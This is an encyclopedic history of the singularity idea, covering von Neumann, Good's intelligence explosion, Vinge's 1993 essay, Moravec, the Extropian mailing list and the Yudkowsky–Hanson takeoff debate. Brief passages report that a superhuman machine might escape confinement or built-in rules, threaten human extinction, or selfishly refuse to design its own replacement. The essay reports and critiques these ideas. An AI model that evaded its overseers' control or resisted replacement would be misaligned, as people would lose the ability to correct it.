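# The singularity movement since the 1990s: its claims about machine intelligence and its influence on technology leaders

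## What the singularity meant before 1990

The singularity movement is a loose succession of writers, mailing lists, institutes and conferences whose members have expected machines to surpass human intelligence within decades and then transform or end human history. It formed in the 1990s around an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and an internet mailing list of people who called themselves Extropians. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought it a mass readership, and some founders and investors of the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have had dealings with it. Its members usually use *singularity* to mean a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change that people can no longer foresee or follow.

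A handful of mathematicians and engineers had published the movement's main ideas by 1990. They wrote for their own purposes, and their ideas fit together less neatly than later writers tend to suggest.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" in this sense comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the first electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

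Histories of the movement rely heavily on that one sentence, probably too heavily. Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word, and he mentions no intelligent machines. When he sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The phrase therefore fits an unpredictable future better than one in which progress becomes infinitely fast.

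Von Neumann's own words on the subject appear in *Can We Survive Technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune. Since the eighteenth century, industry had always had more territory to expand into, which had served as a safety margin. He worried that by the middle of the twentieth century the Earth had become too small, and too poorly organized, for the technology on it.

The idea was not new in the 1950s. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. He later applied it to human thought. Fisher and Severini point out in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that he expected the rate of progress to look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

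### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied the mechanism that von Neumann's remark lacks. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the following argument.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
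2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so the process would feed itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

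Most writers now call such a machine a *superintelligence*, an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. They distinguish it from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual tasks. A *takeoff* is the transition from human-level to far superhuman AI, and it is called hard if it is abrupt and soft if it is gradual.

Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires, since a machine that wrote poor poetry but designed superb computers would also start the loop. The gap in the argument is between the third step and the fourth. A better designer can produce a better machine almost by definition, but the definition doesn't establish how much better the machine will be or how soon it will arrive. If each improvement makes possible a further one 0.8 times as large, the gains run 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and their total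 never exceeds 5. If each improvement instead allows one 1.1 times as large, the total passes 1,100 after fifty rounds and keeps growing. Yudkowsky (2007), the AI theorist around whom the Singularity Institute had formed in 2000, states this condition by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, in that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one other of similar size. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gives no argument in the passage that the ratio exceeds one.

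Even if the ratio is above one, delays still matter, because a new design is useless until somebody builds it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* splits Good's loop into better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. AI would probably automate software first, where delays are shortest, and chip production last, since that requires building new factories. On this account, an explosion could begin with software alone, or it might not begin until new factories are built.

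In 1951, Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and at some stage to take control. In 1959, Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one and set off an "explosion." Muehlhauser (2012) quotes both passages. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), therefore dates the first clear statement of the idea several years too late by crediting it to Good's 1965 paper.

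Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) is the fullest early version and the most candid about what might go wrong. Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would be mainly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. If there was one, people would have to make do with "merely fantastically useful" computers that could translate languages and write uninspired music and poetry, and any explosion in science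 would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. His editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very intelligent machine would make slow progress on them.

In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. No such machine appeared by either date. He was more accurate about how it would be built, expecting the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

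Good attached a condition to his conclusion about the last invention. It holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", according to the full passage in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The condition is strange because if people can trust the machine to answer that question honestly, they already have much of the control they are asking about, and if they can't, the answer is worth little. Many quotations leave the condition out. Bostrom's history and organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* both stop just before it. Good still supported the project, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

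### Three meanings of one word

Von Neumann and Good described different ideas, and later writers added to the confusion by calling both "the singularity". Yudkowsky distinguishes three meanings of the term, each with a modest and a strong form.

*Accelerating change* is the view that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. The strong form holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. The *event horizon* view is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once something smarter takes over that work, the future will become far stranger than most science fiction. The strong form holds that the future will be absolutely unpredictable. The *intelligence explosion* is the loop Good described. In the strong form, the loop runs at the speed of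 transistors instead of neurons and continues up to superintelligence.

The modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Extending present trends in computing to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the explosion claim, under which progress would speed up and break the trend.

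Absolute unpredictability looks like the weakest of the strong claims, because someone who knows what a superior mind is trying to do may be able to predict something about the outcome without knowing its methods. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. He is right that predicting its moves would require playing as well as it did, but a beginner who could not guess a single move could still have predicted that Deep Blue would win their game.

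Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three ideas into "Singularity paste", but his own institute also blurred them. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues introduce Good's intelligence explosion and then write that later authors have called it the technological singularity. Fisher and Severini cite a finer classification that lists nine overlapping theories.

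### Growth with and without a final date

Accelerating growth can be exponential or hyperbolic. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five, the third two and a half, and so on. The total never exceeds twenty years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

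| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

The exponential column uses the formula 2^(t/10) and the hyperbolic column uses 1/(1 − t/20), with t in years. Growth is exponential when its rate is proportional to the current size. Hyperbolic growth of this kind occurs when the rate is proportional to the square of the current size. Good's loop can produce either. If each generation of machines doubles in ability but takes the same ten years to design the next, growth is exponential. If the machines also work twice as fast each time, each design period is half as long as the one before, and growth follows the hyperbolic column.

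Only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense, because it reaches infinity at a finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a formula that reaches infinity in year 20 will stop describing the world some time earlier. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and it has the same shape at every point, so growth always looks gentle behind and steep ahead. Getting a date from exponential progress therefore requires a threshold chosen on other grounds.

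### Brains, chips and molecules

The most important exponential trend was Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. The law is an observation about the chip industry, not a physical necessity. In the popular version, as Bostrom gives it, computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. Over twenty years, it would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at the slower rate and 10,000 at the faster.

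In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. He started with the retina, whose function he understood fairly well because robot vision programs also have to find edges and detect motion. He estimated that matching it would take about a billion calculations a second. He reckoned the whole brain was equivalent to some 10,000 retinas, or ten trillion calculations a second. Extrapolating the trend in computing, he predicted that supercomputers would reach that figure in 2010 and personal computers in about 2030.

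If Moravec had set the brain's computing power a thousand times too low, his dates would slip by only fifteen to twenty years, the time ten more doublings take at the pace of Moore's law. But his method compares only hardware. A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program that makes it think, so Moravec's dates hold only if that program arrives at about the same time as the machine.

Even a brilliant machine designer would have to wait for factories to build its designs. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *nanotechnology* based on molecular machines, called assemblers, that could build objects almost atom by atom and copy themselves. Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in a thousand seconds; after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion. Assemblers could turn superhuman designs into hardware very quickly. The chemist Richard Smalley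 later objected that no assembler could place atoms one at a time, because its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat and too sticky.

Moravec also described *uploading*, copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. In his version, a robot surgeon scans the brain layer by layer, simulates each layer, lets the patient check that nothing feels different, and then removes the tissue. The idea assumes that a mind is a pattern that can survive a change of material. If it can, uploading is another way to reach greater-than-human intelligence, because an uploaded mind could run on faster hardware or in many copies.

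*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits. Bostrom traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". A person can consistently be a transhumanist without believing in the singularity, or the reverse, because the first view is a recommendation and the second is a prediction. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about the singularity, with some finding it likely and others expecting no sudden change from AI.

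### Vinge's column of 1983

Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, connected the word with the mechanism. By his later account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a column of about 900 words in *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction. The column is the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, and Vinge lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."

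Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole. The cause he gave is close to Good's, and the unpredictability that follows is Yudkowsky's event horizon. Vinge said little about how this would happen and, according to Fisher and Severini, held that the technical process could not yet be predicted and did not matter.

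Vinge drew his evidence from his own trade, science fiction. He thought the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers because it made a realistic interstellar future impossible to extrapolate. To set a story more than a century ahead, in his view, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. This shows that people who thought hard about superhuman minds could not imagine what came next, but it gives no reason to believe that anyone would soon build such minds. Vinge did not argue that point at length until his 1993 essay.

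Ulam had printed the word 25 years earlier. Vinge acknowledged this in a 2001 interview that the dictionary quotes, but said that von Neumann's notion was not quite the same as his. Vinge thought the singularity would happen fundamentally because technology would create something smarter than human beings. This distinction was soon lost in a story by Marc Stiegler, printed in *Analog* in April 1989, in which a character credits the singularity to Vinge but explains it as the time when technology will change so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people.

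## Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument

Vinge made his case at length in a 1993 talk, ten years after the *Omni* column, to an audience of mostly NASA staff and contractors. He had a doctorate in mathematics and had just published *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which shared the Hugo Award for best science-fiction novel later that year. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards.

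Vinge presented his argument at Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute on March 30 and 31, 1993. NASA's sponsorship was not an endorsement. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), a volunteer group at the center organized the event to air speculative ideas and held it at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. Another contributor proposed an expedition to survey and eventually colonize the Milky Way.

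*Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the 1960s counterculture, printed a slightly changed version of Vinge's symposium paper that winter. In the symposium text, Vinge wrote "I argue in this paper that" we are on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), omits the opening phrase and states the claim directly.

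### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, a person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, and Vinge (2010) still called the breadth of such projects one of the strongest arguments that a singularity was likely.

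Having several routes helps only if they can fail separately. If each of the four routes had a 30 percent chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. If a single obstacle would block them all, the chance would stay at 30 percent. Vinge said that every route except biology depends largely on better computer hardware, so the chance would be well below 76 percent.

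Vinge based his date largely on the hardware trend in Moravec's *Mind Children*. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated that range in 2010, and as of December 2026 it had not yet passed.

Those dates don't follow from the trend alone. Moravec, who also spoke at the symposium, estimated in NASA's proceedings that machine calculation improved a thousandfold every twenty years. He also estimated that average computers were a million times less capable than people at perception and common sense. At that rate, average computers would catch up in 2033, and the largest ones would do so sooner. Moravec expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040.

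Experts also disagreed about how far computers had to go. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate, the smaller gap would take twenty years to close and the larger about 67.

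As with Moravec's dates, the largest gap in Vinge's argument is the software. Vinge conceded that writing it would probably be tricky and involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not estimate how long after. His date is therefore based on hardware, although by his own account the timing would probably depend on software. He noted that by 2010 computers had reached a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is a hundred times Moravec's 1993 figure for a whole brain, but no machine yet had a human range of abilities.

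In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) later put this worry into a formula he called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Each thousandfold increase in a computer's power would then help by the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in hardware would yield only linear progress in software. He offered this as part of a scenario in which progress stalls and gave no evidence that it was true. In the same talk he told his audience not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", which is awkward because his own dates came from extrapolating trends.

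The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the whole idea of the singularity comes from extrapolating exponential growth to its logical conclusion. I think this is a fair criticism of Vinge's dates but not of the rest of his argument, since a runaway could begin whenever somebody built a capable enough machine, even if progress until then had been irregular.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

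Vinge wrote that once people can build a machine equal to a human being, there is "little doubt" that they can soon build a more intelligent one. He gave no argument for this at that point, but a distinction he drew later in the essay supplies part of one.

*Weak superhumanity* is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, Vinge's figure, it would live through a year in about 32 seconds. A program equal to a human mind would need only a fast enough computer to become weakly superhuman. *Strong superhumanity* is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, though he allowed that the result might differ if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

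Other speakers at the symposium disagreed about how much speed matters. In the panel discussion that NASA published, Moravec argued that more memory and speed make a machine smarter because it can handle bigger problems in the time available. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, replied that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if it had taken Einstein fifty years. An audience member added that the first adding machine was already faster than a person at its one task. Vinge's dog example puts his view closer to Landis's.

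Vinge's claim that the future would be unknowable depended on strong superhumanity, because a human mind that was merely fast would be much less mysterious. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit a problem. He thought ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds and so would fit such beings badly.

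### From greater intelligence to runaway progress

Vinge supported his prediction of runaway progress with an analogy to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as large as the one between people and other animals. He also saw "no reason why" this progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time.

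The analogy is a reasonable argument for one great acceleration, but a much weaker one for a series of them. People have been able to imagine consequences for tens of thousands of years, and they have not used the ability to produce a rapid succession of smarter people. Vinge's only argument for the repeated steps is that he sees no obstacle to them, and there are some obvious candidates. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, a line of objection that the economist Robin Hanson pressed in a 1998 exchange with Vinge. A simulation is also only as good as the simulator's knowledge of the world, and getting that knowledge often requires experiments that can't be sped up.

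Vinge's argument also leaves a gap between weak and strong superhumanity. The evolutionary analogy is about speed, but a fast mind is only weakly superhuman. To become strongly superhuman, it would have to discover how to build a better kind of mind. A fast human might do this, since people study brains and write programs, but a fast dog could not. Vinge assumed that human intelligence is above the necessary threshold.

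When the panel took up the objection that no mind can design one smarter than itself, Vinge agreed that this is true if "design" means understanding the product as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But he said programmers could let their tools generate partial solutions, keep whatever worked and repeat the process. He pointed out that parents don't understand the children they create either. Moravec said robotics already used this method, with an outer program adjusting several thousand settings until performance improved. Developers train today's AI systems in broadly the same way.

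This shows that the step is possible, but Vinge's argument required more than that. Search needs a test of success. Chess has one because each game has a clear result, but it is harder to devise a test that identifies a generally more intelligent mind, especially if the people running it are less intelligent than the candidates.

The speed of the runaway is even less certain. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff as one that might last less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. In a later essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he based this possibility partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet very quickly. But a worm only copies itself onto existing computers and doesn't improve by doing so. He also based it on the rise of humans among the animals, but by 2010 he had come to think that the Cambrian explosion,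 the appearance of many complex life forms about half a billion years ago, might be the closer parallel. That took millions of years, although he expected the coming change to take decades.

### The competition argument

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it deeply. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

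This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against a ban by every country, which is the case Vinge chose. If every government wanted to stop and could check that the others had stopped, none would need to race. His conclusion relies on the unstated assumption that governments could not catch or deter cheating. That may well be true, but he gave no evidence for it, and the one ban he cited comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

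The argument is also hard to reconcile with his view of what the winner would get. Vinge thought that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. In that case, the advantage would not belong to the country that built it first, and a government that understood this would have little reason to hurry. Competition would still push everyone toward the threshold, but they would cross it only if they misjudged the danger or didn't know where the threshold was. Vinge gave a reason to expect the second mistake when he predicted, elsewhere in the essay, that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". His case for inevitability is therefore more convincing if it includes accidents as well as rivalry.

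Carol Stoker, a NASA planetary scientist on the panel, asked whether people wanted to build machines that would put them out of business. Myron Krueger, a virtual reality pioneer, replied that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go", according to NASA's transcript.

Vinge doubted that people could safely confine a superhuman machine or restrain it with built-in rules. He listed human extinction among the possible results and thought there might be worse ones. But he held that people had some freedom to choose how the singularity started, comparing it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger.

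### Intelligence amplification

Vinge hoped that people could use this freedom to favor *intelligence amplification*, raising human intelligence with computers, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought this was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. It was also already under way, mostly through researchers who did not think of their work as intelligence amplification.

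Vinge's suggestions were fairly practical. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers. Engineers could build interfaces that did not tie the user to a desk, and software that let a group work as a single "combination organism". A direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits a second would help some stroke patients. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity first.

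Vinge didn't specify how much amplification makes intelligence superhuman. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. Such teams of person and machine already existed in 1993 and no runaway followed, so his argument needs a higher threshold. The person also still thinks at human speed, so the team can keep accelerating only by handing more of the work to the machine. Vinge made a related point about networks in 2010, noting that the machine side had far more room to grow than a human side of a few billion people.

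Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught people to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one.

In 2005 Vinge returned to the subject and argued, more hopefully, that amplification might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, and let very large numbers of people give advice. He accepted the objection about evolutionary baggage, and proposed to reduce the danger by encouraging public research and spreading the benefits. He thought secret military work would go on regardless. In 2010 he added that abrupt amplification would not be especially safe, though a gradual version might be.

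### Signs that no singularity is coming

In the 1993 essay, Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". The period would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

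In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk on the possibility that the singularity would not happen at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the necessary software. Large projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then stop demanding faster chips that they can't exploit, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without having reached any evident physical limit. In this scenario, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking where the singularity is in 2040.

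These signs would reveal only some of the ways Vinge's prediction could fail. Chips and ordinary software could keep improving for decades while machines remained unable to improve themselves, with neither a stall nor a singularity. Continued progress in computing is therefore weak evidence for his conclusion, although a long stall would have been good evidence against it.

Vinge sketched three futures without a singularity. In the first, nuclear confrontation returns and ends in war. In the second, a smaller population enjoys a peaceful golden age and much longer lives. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the third much more plausible than the golden age, and urged people to establish self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

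The talk did not mean that Vinge had changed his mind, but accounts of what he still believed differ. According to the summary in the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he called a singularity in the next few decades the most likely outcome. In his own notes, he called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome", which is a weaker claim. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent, a singularity at 25 percent and everything else at 15 percent could agree with the notes but not with the summary.

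## The Extropians and their mailing list, 1988–1999

When Vinge addressed the NASA symposium in 1993, a small group in California already had a magazine and an email list for arguing about such ideas. Its members called themselves Extropians, after *extropy*, their word for the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder. Many of them cared at least as much about living longer and shrinking government as about intelligent machines. But people on their list took the singularity seriously enough to criticize it at length, and some of their objections still hold up.

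### From a magazine to a mailing list

Max More grew up in Bristol, England, as Max O'Connor, and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. While there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organization that freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and took the name More as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static". In 1988 he and another graduate student, who went by T.O. Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who knew a leading Extropian well, reports in *The Extropian Creed* that the issue had a print run of 50 copies.

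The Extropians added an email list in 1991, and More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Conferences began in 1994. A website followed in 1996, and the printed magazine moved onto it a year later.

The group was small. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people who followed the list. The institute's office was upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted that the institute was just scraping by. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before 1997. Both accounts could be right, since people can subscribe to a magazine without joining the group behind it, but McClellan's figures are more specific and were published at the time.

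Most members took part in the movement only through its mailing list. In *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), the sociologist James Hughes wrote that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one, and he described a very high volume of messages on the list. Bostrom, who took part, recalled in 2005 that many people first came across transhumanism there in the mid-1990s. He said the quality varied widely, but thought the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

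Several regulars later became influential. McClellan singled out Robin Hanson as the group's chief thinker, partly because he had proposed a market in which people would bet on ideas. Bostrom was then a young philosopher and Yudkowsky a teenager. Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai worked on cryptography and digital money. Dai's website hosts a copy of the list's archive.

Another member, Mark Plus, coined the word *Singularitarian* in 1991 for someone who believes in a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring one about safely. By 2000 Yudkowsky had a separate Singularitarian list, and Goertzel says discussions there led to the Singularity Institute.

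Even so, the singularity was a minor topic at the group's own conferences. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists Moravec as the keynote speaker at the first, in Sunnyvale in 1994, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, at the second, in 1995. Drexler followed in 1997, and Vinge spoke at the 1999 meeting in Berkeley. Other speakers covered aging, cryonics, patent law and the hormone melatonin. Only one session across the four meetings had "singularity" in its title, a 1997 panel on the arrival of AI called "Continuity or Singularity?", whose speakers included Minsky and Hanson.

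### Principles, politics and reputation

In the early 1990s More settled on five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Boundless expansion called for an unlimited lifespan and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits. Spontaneous order covered most of the politics. According to Hughes, More drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand for the belief that a free market creates order without anybody directing it, while the state stifles it.

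Max More applied this literally. He told McClellan that people would use the oceans and the air more rationally if somebody owned them, because anybody can pollute them without paying. Goertzel reports that Extropian doctrine explicitly excluded socialists. In a poll of list members in early 2002, 56 percent described themselves as libertarians or anarchists. In a poll from the same months, more than 80 percent of Extropians were men, and more than half were under thirty.

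The Extropians' stated politics softened in version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, in which More (1998) listed seven principles and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". He now wrote that Extropians could pursue their goals under many kinds of social order, though not under theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian ones. He also rejected plans for a perfect society, preferring a framework in which people could try different arrangements and leave those they disliked.

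More's optimism did not depend on a singularity. He listed artificial intelligence as one of fifteen technologies that would speed up the transformation of human life. He also distinguished practical optimism from faith, which he defined as confidence that an external force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", will solve people's problems. This distinction poses a problem for anyone who expects a superintelligence to solve them. In Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky wanted to build a machine smarter than people and let it work out life extension, nanotechnology and other problems. More could have answered that people would still have to build the machine, but they would then depend on something they did not control.

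The journalist Ed Regis attended the Extropians' first conference and wrote about it for Wired in 1994, which Hughes says greatly increased the group's visibility. The Observer introduced them in March 1995 as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan described their special handshake and a member who hoped to have several bodies, at least one of them female. But he noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

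A remark by Moravec damaged the Extropians more than their handshake did. In 1993 the critic Mark Dery asked him about the social consequences of his robots, and Moravec called them largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but found the remark hard to reconcile with More's hopes for a benevolent superhuman. The mailing list also put people off. Hughes describes abusive attacks on anyone who disagreed, and says some women left because of an adolescent, "hyper-masculine" style of argument.

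Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly in response to this reputation. They wanted an organization for transhumanists of all political views. Bostrom later wrote that they also wanted an academically respectable form of transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. The association's founding declaration endorsed no party or political program. It also warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology might drive intelligent life to extinction.

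Hughes saw the declaration as a sharp break with the Extropians, who he said dismissed such dangers. He became the association's secretary around the time he wrote this, so he had some reason to sharpen the contrast. But Max More contributed to the association's founding documents, and his own principles favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". Hughes also attributes More's milder politics partly to the growing number of non-libertarian transhumanists, and dates the new principles to 2000. But version 3.0 of the principles has a 1998 copyright, a year before the association published the first drafts of its documents. Both groups seem to have been moving away from the early libertarianism at about the same time.

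### Infinity in four years

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the list that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter ones, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied that the outcome depends on how quickly the task gets harder. If the difficulty grows faster than the intelligence, each improvement will take longer than the last.

Yudkowsky (1996) answered with an argument that relies only on speed, in a post headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He made the same argument in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay on his website. The argument is as follows.

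1. Computing power doubles every two years while human researchers do the work.
2. Suppose computers become as capable as those researchers and take over from them. Power then doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.
3. After the first doubling, the researchers run twice as fast and get through two subjective years in one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on.
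4. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

If the sum is S, the terms after the first 2 add up to S/2, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, except that the first doubling takes two years instead of ten. Yudkowsky concluded that recursive improvement of this kind could outpace the difficulty of any task, however steeply it rose.

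Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that power would double every two subjective years. The first objection is less serious. Kitchen (1996), another member, pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument starts from machines that already match human researchers, so greater speed might be enough.

The second objection is central because Yudkowsky had assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which Hanson had questioned. If each doubling takes *k* times as much research effort as the one before, while the researchers' speed still doubles each time, then each doubling takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If *k* is less than 2, the total time to infinity is 4/(2 − *k*) years.

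| *k* | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | never |

Yudkowsky was therefore wrong that faster machines can overcome any increase in difficulty. If each doubling of computing power takes twice the effort of the last, progress only keeps its old pace, and if it takes more than twice the effort, progress slows. It would be hard to tell in advance which case applied. Computing power grows a thousandfold in 16 years if each doubling takes 1.9 times the effort of the last (*k* = 1.9), and in 20 years if *k* is 2, but it becomes infinite in a finite time only in the first case.

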